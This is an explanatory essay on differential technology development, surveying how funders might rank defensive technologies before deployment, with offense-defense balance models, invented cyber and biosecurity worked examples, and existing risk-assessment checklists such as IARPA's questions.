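# Ranking technologies by how much they help defenders, before they are deployed

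## What are these rankings for, and where did the idea come from?

Differential technology development means influencing the order in which technologies arrive, so that those that reduce a risk come before those that increase it. This requires a hard judgment about which undeployed technologies will help defenders most. A ranking records that judgment as an ordered list, intended for funders and governments. For example, a foundation may have forty proposals, from air filters to programs that find software bugs, and money for only five. It cannot wait to see how all forty turn out, because by then its money would no longer change which technologies came first.

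Markets produce some protective technology without such help. Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, gives the example of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024). Three Comets crashed in the first year, the plane never really recovered, and rival manufacturers quickly learned to build safer ones. Nielsen expects markets to do much worse when the harm falls on third parties, takes decades to appear or is hard to measure. Pandemics and attacks on shared software fit that description fairly well, so protection against them depends more on funders choosing what to build.

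Offense, in this literature, means acting against other people in ways that harm them, whether with a missile, a pathogen or malware. Defense means preventing, detecting, withstanding or repairing such harm. A dual-use technology serves both purposes. For example, a program that finds security flaws in software can be used to fix them or to exploit them. Because so many candidates are dual-use, writers usually discuss the offense-defense balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to succeed in a specified conflict relative to what the defender must spend to stop the attack.

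### If bans leak, change the order

Anders Sandberg suggests in *Differential Technology Development* that the first people to follow the practice were the Mohists, followers of Mo Zi in China's Warring States era, who tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours and taught cities how to survive a siege. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the modern version in *Existential Risks* (2002), a survey of ways humanity might come to a permanent end.

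Bostrom doubts that a ban can stop a technology with large commercial potential that needs neither rare materials nor big factories, because somebody somewhere will probably build it. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach of a ban on nanobots that copy themselves in the wild could kill everyone. Governments can still influence the speed and order of development, so Bostrom wants them to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, he would speed up vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and hold back biological warfare agents. This has to happen before many independent actors have a dangerous capability, because it is extremely hard to contain after that.

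Sandberg's survey of past bans partly supports the premise. Bans tend to hold where a technology needs large, costly and visible infrastructure, where few people want it, or where a single authority decides. They tend to fail for technologies that need only a small lab or a laptop. The US government's attempt to contain strong encryption in the 1990s largely failed because code spreads so easily. None of the bans was completely effective, but Nielsen answers that he benefits from the locks on his house even though they won't stop a determined burglar. Slowing some technologies down therefore remains an option, and a list of what to speed up covers only half of Bostrom's proposal.

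*Existential Risks* also contains something like an early ranking. Bostrom put superintelligence among the technologies most worth promoting because he thought it would shorten the dangerous period between the first nanoreplicators and adequate defenses against them. Nielsen suspects that few people today would say that work on superintelligence reduces risk. He adds that the argument fails if superintelligence helps the builders of nanobots more than it helps the defenders. In 2002 many people were worrying publicly about nanotechnology and fewer about AI, and Nielsen wonders how much of the classification reflected those worries.

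### The Oxford paper and its classes

Twenty years later five researchers, four of them at Oxford, tried to put the idea into a form that governments could use. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs, Swett, Dafoe and Sandberg, 2022) addressed the field of responsible innovation, which asks scientists and funders to think about the social effects of research while it is still under way. Sandbrink and colleagues considered a whole portfolio of technologies, where the field had mostly looked at one at a time, because some technologies change how dangerous others are.

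They sort technologies by what they do to a particular risk. Risk-increasing technologies raise it, and these are the candidates for delay. The ones that lower it come in three classes, which Sandberg's chapter defines with examples:

- A safety technology modifies the risky technology itself. Carbon capture does this for a fossil-fuel power plant, and so did the coded locks, called permissive action links, that began to guard nuclear weapons against misuse in the 1960s.
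- A defensive technology leaves the risky technology as it is and reduces the danger from it. Sandberg's example is the seat belt.
- A substitute does the same job with less risk, as the replacements for ozone-depleting chemicals do.

The boundaries between these classes are blurry. A seat belt could as easily count as a safety technology, since it comes bolted to the car. The class also depends on which technology one names as the source of the risk. Rewriting old software in a language that rules out common memory errors is defensive if the danger is hacking tools, but a substitute if the danger is the old code. This ambiguity matters little to a funder, who cares about how much harm a technology prevents. In practice, though, even a well-designed device reduces no risk until people use it properly. Military resentment delayed use of the nuclear locks for years, and somebody may have deliberately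 set the codes to a string of zeros.

Low-emission energy is the model case for this approach. Backers of solar power meant it to replace fossil fuels and kept paying for it while it was still too expensive to compete. Sandberg describes the fall in price with Swanson's law, an experience curve in which the price of a solar module drops by about 20% each time the cumulative volume shipped doubles. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase in volume, bring the price down to about 11% of the original (0.8¹⁰). Early funding increased the volume shipped, so prices fell sooner.

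Solar power is an easy precedent for ranking defenses, though. It was fairly clear that cheap clean electricity would do good, and no adversary was looking for a way around it. People who build defenses against hackers or bioterrorists have to expect adversaries to look for ways around them.

Sandbrink and colleagues say it is "sometimes viable" to tell in advance which technologies will protect people, and they kept that phrase in the published version of their paper, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024). In the first abstract, they proposed a "principle" of responsible innovation. In a 2023 revision, they presented the approach more modestly, as one lens among others and no substitute for broader governance.

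Sandberg says a technology's risks are easier to foresee when they follow from one of its defining features. Physicists could foresee the destructiveness of nuclear weapons from the gap in energy scale between chemical and nuclear reactions. Gradual improvement also makes foresight easier. For example, the falling cost of reading DNA lets anyone anticipate that keeping a genome private will become nearly impossible. It also helps when a technology spreads slowly, because people can watch its effects and respond, as they did with cars.

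Sandberg's examples of failed foresight are at least as instructive. Hiram Maxim said that his machine gun would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet officials told Pyotr Ufimtsev that his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar had no significant military or economic value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it for the stealth bomber. If Cold War military censors could miss that, a grant committee could also miss important uses of a technology. Sandberg also concedes that foresight is worse for general-purpose technologies and for effects that arrive through several steps. This is a problem for ranking AI tools, which are among the most general-purpose tools.

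He is somewhat reassured by having many funders judge projects separately, because a good project needs only one believer to get built. But a harmful project also needs only one backer. If each of ten funders independently has a 10% chance of wrongly backing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Sandberg, who knows this problem well as the unilateralist's curse, proposes that evaluators coordinate or pool what they know.

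### Buterin's version

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, brought the idea to a wider audience and made it more political. He proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in a November 2023 essay on techno-optimism and restated it in *d/acc* (2025). He urges people to build technologies that shift the balance toward defense without giving central authorities more power. The "d" stands for decentralized and democratic as well as differential and defensive.

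Because of that condition about central power, two funders could agree on every fact about a surveillance system and still put it at opposite ends of their lists. Bostrom thought surveillance could reduce a wide range of risks and saw a strong case for pursuing it vigorously. Buterin gives compulsory monitoring devices as an example of the extreme control he wants to avoid, because central power is often the source of the risk. Bostrom also thought that an advance which helps both sides equally was still welcome in the hands of responsible countries, whereas Buterin wants tools that keep people safe whoever is in charge.

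Buterin illustrates which technologies he would rank highest with a scene set in 2042. A new virus appears. Pocket air testers get a software update to detect it, open-source vaccine instructions are on the way, and filtered indoor air has already cut transmission. About 60% of people follow simple advice (put on a mask if the tester beeps, stay home if infected), and the outbreak dies away within two months. The scene includes no estimate of how much each measure contributes, which a funder choosing between air filters and air testers would need.

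Buterin found the objection from people in AI safety most compelling. They said that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, building good things will not be enough, and somebody has to slow the bad ones. In 2025 he replied by supporting legal liability and, if something stronger was needed, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. He regards both as stopgaps, because what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years.

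*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is more pessimistic about defense. It accepts that d/acc could avert some risks, but argues that d/acc would be enough by itself only if defenses worked in every relevant domain, against every weapon of mass destruction, which it considers too much to expect. If this is right, a single ranked list can mislead, because the top five projects might all protect computers and do nothing against a plague.

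### Too early to know, too late to change

The trouble with choosing early is known as the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, a British scholar who wrote about the social control of technology around 1980. While a technology is young, people can still change its course fairly cheaply, but they cannot yet see what it will do. By the time they can, industries and habits have grown up around it, and change is slow and expensive. Sandberg makes the point that people with a stake in a technology rarely know about it when they could influence it most. Ranking technologies before deployment means judging them before their effects are clear, so that people can act on the ranking while change is still fairly easy.

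Late defenses and slower adoption can both soften the dilemma. The first abstract of *Differential technology development* held that the approach can still be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology, and a late defense is better than none. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) analyses how fast society should scale up a technology while still learning whether it is good or bad. In an extension of the model, a bad technology can turn into a good one at a rate that depends on time and the scale of use. Wider use never raises the rate and may lower it, so harms can become harder to fix once the technology is everywhere. Waiting then gives society time to learn about the technology and build remedies, though someone still has to decide which remedies to build.

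Nielsen is not sure that "defensive" is a stable property of a technology. Some well-informed people tell him that brain-computer interfaces are obviously defensive, since they might help humans keep up with AI, while others find them obviously offensive, since a company or government could use them to dominate people. Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" program was meant to shield the United States from nuclear missiles, but many analysts thought it would make an American first strike more likely by reducing the threat of retaliation. Nuclear weapons kept for retaliation can devastate another country, but their purpose is to deter an attack. Some people see geoengineering as a climate remedy, and others see it as a reckless danger. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who withholds it from the other side.

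These cases are not equally strong. Nielsen thinks vaccines are clearly protective. Several of the others are easier to classify once the evaluator specifies who is attacking whom, and with what. The missile shield is little or no easier, because its effect depends on what each government expects the other to do next, which can't be determined by inspecting the hardware. Ranking technologies also takes more information than labeling them, because a funder needs some idea of how much each will help. Nielsen's correspondents cannot agree on whether the effect is helpful or harmful.

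He does think some cases are clear, and gives flame-retardant building materials as an example. The example is slightly unfortunate, because builders once valued asbestos for resisting fire, and asbestos appears later in the same notes among products that were introduced as miracles with little oversight.

Nielsen is tempted to deal with problems only when they are imminent or well understood, but he does not settle on this alternative. Since funders are already spending money on the idea, he asks for regular re-evaluation, independent judgments from varied sources, and more historical study of which technologies surprised people. Nielsen (2023), *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, had earlier raised a harder possibility. There may be "recipes for ruin", devices so destructive and so easy to make that people are safe only while nobody knows how to make them, and there would be no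 defensive technology to rank against them.

### Four candidates

These difficulties affect some technologies more than others, as four current examples show. AI tools that find software flaws help both maintainers and intruders, so much depends on who finds a flaw first. AI translation of old code into memory-safe languages, such as Rust, removes whole classes of bugs in which a program reads or writes memory it should not, and it offers attackers little. Microbial forensics uses genetic and other evidence to trace a pathogen to its source, which might deter an attacker who was counting on anonymity. AI protein design creates new proteins, which could include vaccine components or toxins.

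Governments still have little evidence to guide such choices. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" that closely resembles Collingridge's. Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, but may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. The review reports more evidence of attackers, including state-associated groups, using AI in real cyber operations. It also reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. It makes no specific policy recommendations, so governments and funders still have to choose which defenses to speed up and in what order.

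## What exactly would a ranking measure?

A funder comparing air filters with a program that finds software bugs needs one quantity that applies to both, and the obvious candidate is harm. The harm to expect from one type of attacker in a year is the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the loss when it does. Criminals, terrorists and governments differ on all of these, so the evaluator works out the product for each type of attacker and adds up the results:

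H = Σ (nᵢ × pᵢ × Lᵢ)

Here i indexes the types of attacker, n is the number of attempts per year, p is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and L is the loss per success, in dollars or lives.

The differential defensive benefit of a technology is H in the world without it minus H in the world with it. This equals the harm the technology prevents by helping defenders minus the harm it adds by helping attackers, so the benefit can be negative.

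In an invented example, criminals attack a country's hospitals 1,000 times a year, succeed 2% of the time and do $500,000 of damage per success, for a total of $10 million a year. A hostile state attacks only twice a year, but it succeeds 25% of the time and does $100 million of damage per success, for a total of $50 million a year. A tool that halves the criminals' success rate saves $5 million a year, while one that lowers the state's success rate from 25% to 20% saves $10 million. If the first tool also leaks to the state and raises the state's success rate by three percentage points, it adds $6 million of harm a year. Its net benefit is then minus $1 million a year, even though it works against the criminals as intended.

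A ranking also has to count money and time. Funding usually makes a technology arrive sooner, and seldom creates one that would never have existed. A sensible score is therefore the fall in H from having the technology for one extra year, divided by the cost of bringing it forward by a year. If $4 million brings the tool against the hostile state forward by a year, the spending prevents $2.50 of harm per dollar. The value of an extra year also depends on when it comes. An extra year of a fast vaccine system is worth more when thousands of people can make a dangerous pathogen than when only a few laboratories can.

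### Usefulness, the current balance, and what would have come anyway

A technology can be very useful and still score close to zero. Buterin's chart of technologies in *d/acc* includes an axis from helping people "survive" to helping them "thrive", and he notes that many technologies do both. Solar panels and batteries support economic growth and also make a place harder to cripple, but only the second effect lowers H. An AI coding assistant might score below zero despite enormous sales. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) expects faster programming to leave defenders with more code to protect, and possibly code that is harder for people to understand.

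The score also differs from the current balance between attackers and defenders in a domain. Scholars have argued for decades about whether cyberspace favors attackers, and Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, doesn't try to settle the debate. He thinks the aim should be to push the balance further toward defense, whichever side is ahead now. This seems right for a funder too, because a domain where attackers are far ahead may have no affordable remedy, while one where defenders are doing fairly well may have a cheap remedy that nobody has built.

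The value of funding a technology also depends on whether it would have come anyway. In another invented example, two projects each cost $5 million. Project A would prevent $100 million of harm a year, but several companies are about to build it, so the money brings it forward by only a tenth of a year. That is worth $10 million, or $2 per dollar spent. Project B would prevent only $20 million a year, but nobody else is working on it and the money brings it forward by three years. That is worth $60 million, or $12 per dollar spent. B belongs well above A on a funder's list, although A is the more protective technology. The arrival date without funding is probably one of the least certain inputs, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the funder had done nothing.

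### The balance as a ratio of costs

Much of the literature uses the offense-defense balance, which compares costs. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones defined it as how much an attacking state must invest to win, relative to the defender's investment. If an attacker must spend $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million, the balance is 3:1.

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) identifies two unstated assumptions in this definition. One is that the ratio stays the same at every level of spending, so that $6 million would be just enough to beat $2 million. The other is that an attack either succeeds or fails, and that spending determines which. But an attempt to disrupt a country's power grid with malware may succeed partly, or only with some probability.

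They replace the single ratio with a contest success function, a formula borrowed from economics. It gives the success S that an attacker can expect for any pair of investments, A by the attacker and D by the defender:

E[S] = F(A, D)

Success could mean square miles of captured territory or the number of usable software flaws. Investment could be in dollars, in tank divisions or in hours of work. Garfinkel and Dafoe then define two measures of the balance:

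- *Ratio-for-success* fixes how much success the attacker wants, S\*. It is the defender's investment divided by the smallest attacker investment that achieves it: D / min{A : F(A, D) = S\*}.
- *Success-from-a-ratio* fixes the ratio R\* of the defender's spending to the attacker's. It is the success the attacker can then expect: F(D/R\*, D).

A higher value of either measure means an easier attack. Lynn-Jones put the attacker's cost in the numerator, so a higher value of his ratio means a harder attack. Anyone comparing published balances has to check whether higher values mean easier or harder attacks.

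Both measures depend on D, so the balance can change simply because everybody spends more, with no new kind of weapon on either side.

### Why more spending can help attackers first and defenders later

Garfinkel and Dafoe's clearest case is the search for zero days, which are software flaws that the developers and users don't yet know about. Suppose a system contains V flaws. Attackers and defenders search independently, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average until none are left. An attacker gets a zero day by finding a flaw that the defender has missed. The expected number is the attacker's finds times the share of flaws that the defender has not found:

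E[S] = min(V, A) × (V − min(V, D)) / V

If a system has ten flaws and both sides put equal effort into searching, the attacker can expect 1.6 zero days when each side spends two units of effort and 2.5 when each spends five. The number falls back to 1.6 at eight units and to zero at ten, when the defender has found everything. At low levels of effort, the two sides mostly find different flaws, so extra searching gives the attacker more to use. As effort grows, the defender finds so many that few are left for the attacker alone.

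A better search tool that everyone can use works like an increase in both sides' effort. The same tool could therefore be harmful if it takes both sides from two units of effort to three, but protective if it takes them from seven to eight. A funder who does not know where the world is on this curve cannot tell whether to put the tool at the top of the list or leave it off.

Ground invasions follow a similar pattern. By an old rule of thumb, attackers need about three times the defender's strength where they try to break through. Small armies cannot guard a whole front, so attackers can look for a gap and concentrate there. Before the Normandy landings, the Allies used deception to make the Germans spread their forces over many possible landing sites. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that with much larger armies on both sides, the Germans could have defended all those sites more easily. With much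 smaller ones, the Allies might not have landed enough troops to achieve anything.

The curve will turn down again if the defender can eventually cover every route of attack, and if fully covering a route more or less closes it. Garfinkel and Dafoe don't claim this is the only way it can happen, but they doubt that missile defense meets the first condition. In one simple model, the expected number of hits on a ship is Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A), where A is the number of attacking missiles, D the number of interceptors, P the chance that an interceptor hits its missile, and Q the chance that a missile that gets through hits the ship. If P is 50%, Q is 100%, and there is one interceptor per missile, ten missiles produce an average of five hits and a hundred produce fifty. Doubling both arsenals doubles the expected number of hits, because a ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors.

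Software defenders may also never reach the end of the curve that favors them. The model has a fixed stock of flaws, but programmers keep adding new ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect a decisive advantage for defense only if defenders can find the large majority of flaws faster than new ones appear. The most capable AI models also need a lot of computing power to run. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that defenders may be unable to afford them across everything they have to protect, while an attacker can afford to point one at a single weak spot.

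Even a perfectly measured cost ratio would leave out part of H, because it has no term for how often people attack or how much harm an attack does. In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Rebecca Slayton argues that any measure has to include an operation's value to both sides as well as its cost. Her main case is Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. A policy brief on her work from Harvard's Belfer Center concludes that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and had relatively little effect. An attacker who badly wants to delay a nuclear program may still consider that money well spent. The costs are also hard to estimate. Lohn and several colleagues had earlier found estimates for offensive cyber operations that differed by a factor of a million.

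### Which attacker, which goal, which defender

Lohn shows that a phrase like "AI helps defense" leaves out a lot of detail. He collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace and nine that defenders do, and added 48 propositions about the character of cyber conflict compiled by other scholars. He then considered how AI might strengthen or weaken each one. He found 44 possible effects, pointing in different directions, but no overall answer. In its summary, CSET, the Georgetown center where Lohn works, says this is because attackers and defenders have too many different goals and too many ways of reaching them.

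His attackers include states, criminals, terrorists, political activists, thrill seekers and insiders. A criminal seeking a ransom usually wants to strike soon after getting in, while a spying state may want to stay inside a network for years. A tool that detects intruders after a month would therefore help a lot against the spies but do almost nothing against the criminals. Insiders already have access, so keeping outsiders out does little to stop them. Each type of attacker is a separate row in the sum, and a technology can lower one row while raising another.

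Who the defender is matters as much. Lohn points out that installing a patch, a repair for a flaw, usually takes much longer than writing it, because an update can require downtime, interfere with other systems or cause an outage of its own. He therefore sees more opportunity in AI that tests updates than in AI that writes them. A score that ignored installation would be much too high for patch-writing software.

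He also describes a harm that a count of attacks would miss. Internet voting would be convenient but hard to protect, and defenders may choose not to offer services like it. If attackers become more capable, defenders may also withdraw services that people already use, even if nobody has attacked them. L has to include these losses. Otherwise, a technology that led every hospital to go offline for fear of attack would appear to have made hospitals safer.

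Lohn calls his assessments preliminary and does not weigh the arguments against each other. His lists are a good guide to which rows to include in the sum, but they don't give the numbers for those rows.

Murphy and Stone (2025) object in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that defenders reach the reassuring end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve only if they spend the money. Large technology companies do. Google, for example, used AI to find a bug in the SQLite database engine and fixed it before the code was released. But many other companies, which Murphy and Stone call "trailing-edge organizations", run old software, have few security staff and install patches late. They cite British government figures showing that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any cybersecurity training in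 the past year.

These companies have survived partly because attacking them wasn't worth the trouble. Skilled attackers are scarce and expensive. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that an attack on a small manufacturer takes $10,000 of skilled labor and has a 5% chance of yielding $100,000. The expected return is $5,000, so nobody attacks. If AI cuts the labor cost to $1,000, the attack becomes profitable. The manufacturer's defenses are no worse, and p and L have not changed, but n has gone from zero to a possibly large number. An evaluator who tests only whether a tool makes break-ins more likely to succeed would miss this increase in attacks.

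Murphy and Stone may be a little too pessimistic about the small companies, since they acknowledge that anyone who uses Apple's devices or Google's servers gets some protection from Apple or Google. But their distinction makes a single score for a cyber tool hard to defend, because the score could be positive for Google and negative for a small-town water company.

Slayton reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. Replying to a reviewer on H-Diplo, a forum for historians of diplomacy, she said that nobody can separate information technology from the skills needed to create, use and repurpose it, and she proposed focusing on the skills. If she is right, "AI flaw finder" is an incomplete entry for a ranked list, and "AI flaw finder, for hospitals with two IT staff" would be closer to something an evaluator could score.

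### Three countries and more than three balances

So far the attacker and the defender have had fixed roles. That is reasonable when the attacker is a lone bioterrorist, but rival states can each attack the other. A 2026 essay on the blog The Course Correct works through the case of rival states using three imaginary countries called Countryland, Nationplace and Stateground. It divides the attacker's cost by the defender's, so a ratio above one favors defense.

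The balance between attack and defense can change even when the army stays the same. Suppose Countryland wants half of Nationplace's territory. Nationplace is mountainous, so attacking costs three times as much as defending, and the balance is 3:1. If Countryland wants all of the territory, the balance is 1:1 because Nationplace's small population has too large an area to defend. If Countryland invades Stateground instead, the balance is 1:2 because Stateground has long, exposed coasts.

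Nationplace could also attack Countryland, which is flat and exposed. Here the balance is 1:6, heavily in favor of the attacker. The essay multiplies the balances for the two directions to get the compound offense-defense balance, an idea it takes from the political scientists Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann:

3:1 × 1:6 = 1:2

The result is below one, and the essay concludes that both countries have a reason to strike first, even though Countryland's attack would be expensive.

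This conclusion is slightly too strong. Rearranged, the product equals Countryland's cost of attack divided by its cost of defense, times the same ratio for Nationplace. A product of one half therefore guarantees that attack is cheaper than defense for at least one of them, but not for both. In the essay's own figures, attack is cheaper than defense for Countryland (3 against 6), but the two cost Nationplace the same (1 and 1). The essay concludes that Nationplace would prefer attack because its cost advantage over Countryland is sixfold when it attacks and only threefold when it defends. Still, the compound balance shows that a country can have a strong defense in one direction and remain in a dangerous relationship.

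Next, Countryland builds enormous walls along its borders, which raise the balance against a Nationplace attack from 1:6 to 1:1 and the compound balance to 3:1. But Stateground has a secret stock of highly transmissible biological weapons, which it had never used for fear that the disease would come back across the border. The walls remove much of that fear, and the compound balance between Countryland and Stateground is now, say, 1:50. The essay takes the geometric mean of the two compound balances, √(3 × 0.02), and gets about 0.24, or roughly 1:4, so by this measure the walls have left the whole system favoring attackers.

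The story is contrived, and the essay admits that simple averaging may be the wrong way to combine conflicts. A geometric mean gives a border skirmish and a plague the same weight. The essay mentions weighting each conflict by its expected harm, as H does. In H, the walls lower the Nationplace row but raise n in the Stateground row, and the plague's L is so large that the increase outweighs the reduction. An evaluator who had not thought to include Stateground would have ranked the walls first.

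More broadly, the essay criticizes what it calls "naive defensive acceleration", the belief that building enough defensive technology will produce safety with little help from alliances or diplomacy. It still supports careful defensive work, especially in biology. For a ranking, its argument is mainly a reason to list many attackers and ask how each would respond.

### Defending what?

A more basic objection is that defense protects whatever already exists, and some of what exists is bad. For example, a dictator could use AI models to monitor what people write and delete dissenting opinions. Research on making models resist users who try to trick them into breaking their rules, which seems clearly defensive, would make it harder for dissidents to get around this censorship. Researchers who publish their methods have little control over who uses them. A ruler with excellent bunkers might also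 be more willing to start a war.

One reply is that most of the harms in question, such as pandemics and ransomware in hospitals, are ones that almost everybody wants to prevent, whatever political reforms they favor. This applies to much of biodefense, but it doesn't help much with surveillance or censorship.

Buterin responds by requiring that defense not add to central power. He wants defense like that of democratic Switzerland, not that of feudal lords in their castles. He also thinks that free societies do best when defense is easy. When it is hard, he expects a war of all against all that ends in rule by the strongest. But castles made defense easier, and they protected the lords most. Easier defense is therefore not enough to keep a society free, and evaluators would also have to check each technology separately against Buterin's condition.

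The formula can address part of the objection by including a government acting against its own citizens as one of the attacker types. An encrypted messaging app then gets credit for protecting dissidents, and a censorship system that is hard to evade gets a penalty. Evaluators will still disagree about L, because a successful attack on a hated regime is a loss to some people and a gain to others. The formula can't settle that disagreement, but a funder can at least state whose losses count before ranking anything, so that others can see which disagreements are about facts.

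### A flaw finder, with invented numbers

AI tools that find software flaws, one of the four candidates introduced earlier, show how easily a score can change sign. All the numbers in this example are invented.

A widely used program contains 100 serious flaws that nobody has found. Without the tool, attackers find 10% of them in a year, and defenders find and repair 20%. The two sides search independently, so defenders have repaired two of the ten flaws that attackers find, leaving eight that attackers can use. Attackers try each usable flaw 50 times a year, one attempt in ten succeeds, and each success costs $200,000. A usable flaw therefore costs $1 million a year, and H is $8 million.

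Then the tool comes out and everybody gets it. Attackers now find 20% of the flaws and defenders find 80%. If defenders repair a share r of what they find, the number of usable flaws is

100 × 0.2 × (1 − 0.8r) = 20 − 16r

| Share of found flaws that defenders repair | Flaws attackers can use | Harm per year | Differential defensive benefit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | $4 million | +$4 million |
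| 75% | 8 | $8 million | 0 |
| 50% | 12 | $12 million | −$4 million |
| 25% | 16 | $16 million | −$8 million |

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model treats a flaw as closed once the defender has found it, which corresponds to the top row. The bottom row shows the result if defenders get the tool but hire nobody. They can still repair only 20 flaws a year, which was all they found before but is a quarter of the 80 they find now. Harm doubles, even though the tool helps defenders find flaws far more than it helps attackers find them. To keep harm at its earlier level, defenders must make 60 repairs a year, three times as many as before. A repair counts only once users have installed it, so Lohn's point about slow installation applies in full.

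The break-even point also depends on the other assumptions. If both sides use the same tool, they may well find the same flaws. If every flaw that attackers find is among the 80 that defenders find, the number of usable flaws becomes 20 × (1 − r), and the break-even share falls from 75% to 60%. This agrees with Garfinkel and Dafoe's finding that overlapping discoveries favor the defender. Access matters even more. If only the defenders get the tool, attackers still find ten flaws, and the defenders break even with the same 20 repairs a year as before.

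People would also adapt. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance* gives an example in which the price of a barrel of oil doubles from $100 to $200. A plastics maker who can use $150 of vegetable oil instead pays only $50 more, so the price rise overstates the damage. Criminals who can no longer exploit software flaws could turn to the next cheapest way in, such as tricking employees into giving up passwords, and the true gain in the top row would then be less than $4 million. Defenders with a long queue of repairs could switch off their most exposed services, which might also reduce the loss in the bottom row, although losing those services would have a cost.

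The example also shows a problem with scoring each project on a list separately. Extra repair staff without the tool are worth nothing here, because the defenders already repair everything they find. The tool without extra staff is worth minus $8 million a year. A funder who scored the two projects separately would reject both, even though the tool combined with enough staff to repair all 80 flaws would bring a benefit of $4 million.

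## What do the existing checklists and scoring schemes ask?

Nobody has the numbers needed to apply the harm formula to a technology that does not exist yet. People who must judge technologies early therefore ask experts easier questions, such as how soon a rival could copy a tool or how bad an attack with it could be. The main schemes come from intelligence work, biosecurity and AI governance. They were designed mainly to find dangerous technologies, so a funder looking for protective ones can reuse many of their questions but few of the existing answers.

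### Would we regret having built it?

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds high-risk research for American intelligence agencies. When Jason Matheny directed it, from 2015 to 2018, people who proposed a program had to answer the Heilmeier questions, named after George Heilmeier, who ran the Pentagon's research agency DARPA in the 1970s. Proposers explain what they want to do, how people do it today, what is new, who would care, what the risks are, how much money and time the work needs, and how to tell whether it is succeeding.

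In an interview, Statecraft's *How to Predict the Future* (2023), Matheny points out that none of this covers what rivals will do in response. IARPA added six sets of questions under him:

1. How long would a major rival nation need to turn the technology into a weapon after learning about it? How long would a terrorist group with al-Qaeda's resources in the 2000s need?
2. Would we regret having developed it if it leaked, and how much of our head start would last?
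3. How could foreign intelligence services misread the program, and what would make that less likely?
4. Can we develop defenses before the offensive capabilities, or alongside them?
5. Could design features make the technology harder to steal, copy or mass-produce?
6. Which red-team exercises, in which people act as the attacker, would help to answer these questions, and whose opinions would you respect?

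The question about regret is probably the most useful of these for a ranking, because the proposer has to estimate the harm if a rival gets the technology. Matheny thinks it is prudent to assume at least a 10% chance that somebody will steal even a highly classified technology. Suppose a tool is worth $10 million to its owner while it stays secret, but costs the owner $100 million if a rival gets it. At a 10% chance of theft, its expected value in millions of dollars is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100, or −1. At 5%, it is 4.5. The decision can depend on how well people judge their own security, which Matheny says they tend to overestimate because they work among guards, gates and disconnected computers.

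IARPA's questions have no scoring scale. A proposer defends the answers before the office director and several rounds of reviewers. Matheny compares this process to a dissertation defense crossed with a pitch to a venture capitalist. It produces a yes or no for each program, so a funder with forty proposals would still have to compare forty sets of answers. Matheny also complains that the Heilmeier list has no question about whether the work would get done anyway. None of his six additions covers this, although when a technology would arrive without funding can determine which of two projects is better to fund.

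### High, medium and low

Jonathan Tucker, an expert on chemical and biological weapons, edited *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security* (2012), in which specialists assessed 14 current technologies in biology and chemistry under the same headings so that the ratings could be compared. Michael Moodie's review for the Arms Control Association, *Managing the Security Risks of Emerging Technologies*, describes the scoring. Tucker's team rated the risk of misuse as high, medium or low on four criteria: accessibility, ease of misuse, the size of the potential harm and how soon misuse could happen. They used the same scale for governability, meaning how easily governments and others could control the technology. They based this rating on the technology's maturity, the number of disciplines it combines, whether it is mostly hardware or information, how fast it is advancing and how far it has spread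 internationally.

Only chemical microprocess devices, miniature reactors that give precise control over chemical reactions, ranked high on both risk and governability, so Tucker and his co-author Kirk Bansak made them the top priority. Five technologies with a mix of high and medium scores came next, including protein engineering and the synthesis of viral genomes. An extremely dangerous technology can miss the top of this list if it is hard to govern. A ranking of defenses should similarly consider whether funding can speed up each defense, since a grant is poorly spent on one that it can't.

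Moodie wonders whether another group of equal expertise would have reached the same conclusions in every case. The book gives some reason to doubt it. Another review, *Innovation, Dual use, and Security* (Sprinkle, 2013), reports that Alexander Kelle, a contributor to the book, objected to sorting technologies into hardware and information because DNA is a physical thing that also encodes information. If a specialist cannot decide where his own subject belongs, two outside raters could easily classify it differently.

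Tucker also left out motives. He thought that guesses about who would want to misuse a technology lacked evidence, so he presumed that some people would. Moodie considers this an oversimplification and cites one of the book's historical chapters against it. Amiton began as an insecticide and became the basis for a nerve agent only through the work of a network of officials and companies. The presumption is also a problem for ranking defenses, because it takes the number of attempted attacks as given and so gives no credit to a technology that works by deterring attackers.

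The US Department of Defense later asked the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, for a way to assess synthetic biology. The committee behind the National Academies' *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018) chose four factors:

- how usable the technology is
- how usable the result would be as a weapon
- what skills, resources and organization an attacker would need
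- how well society could prevent or limit the damage.

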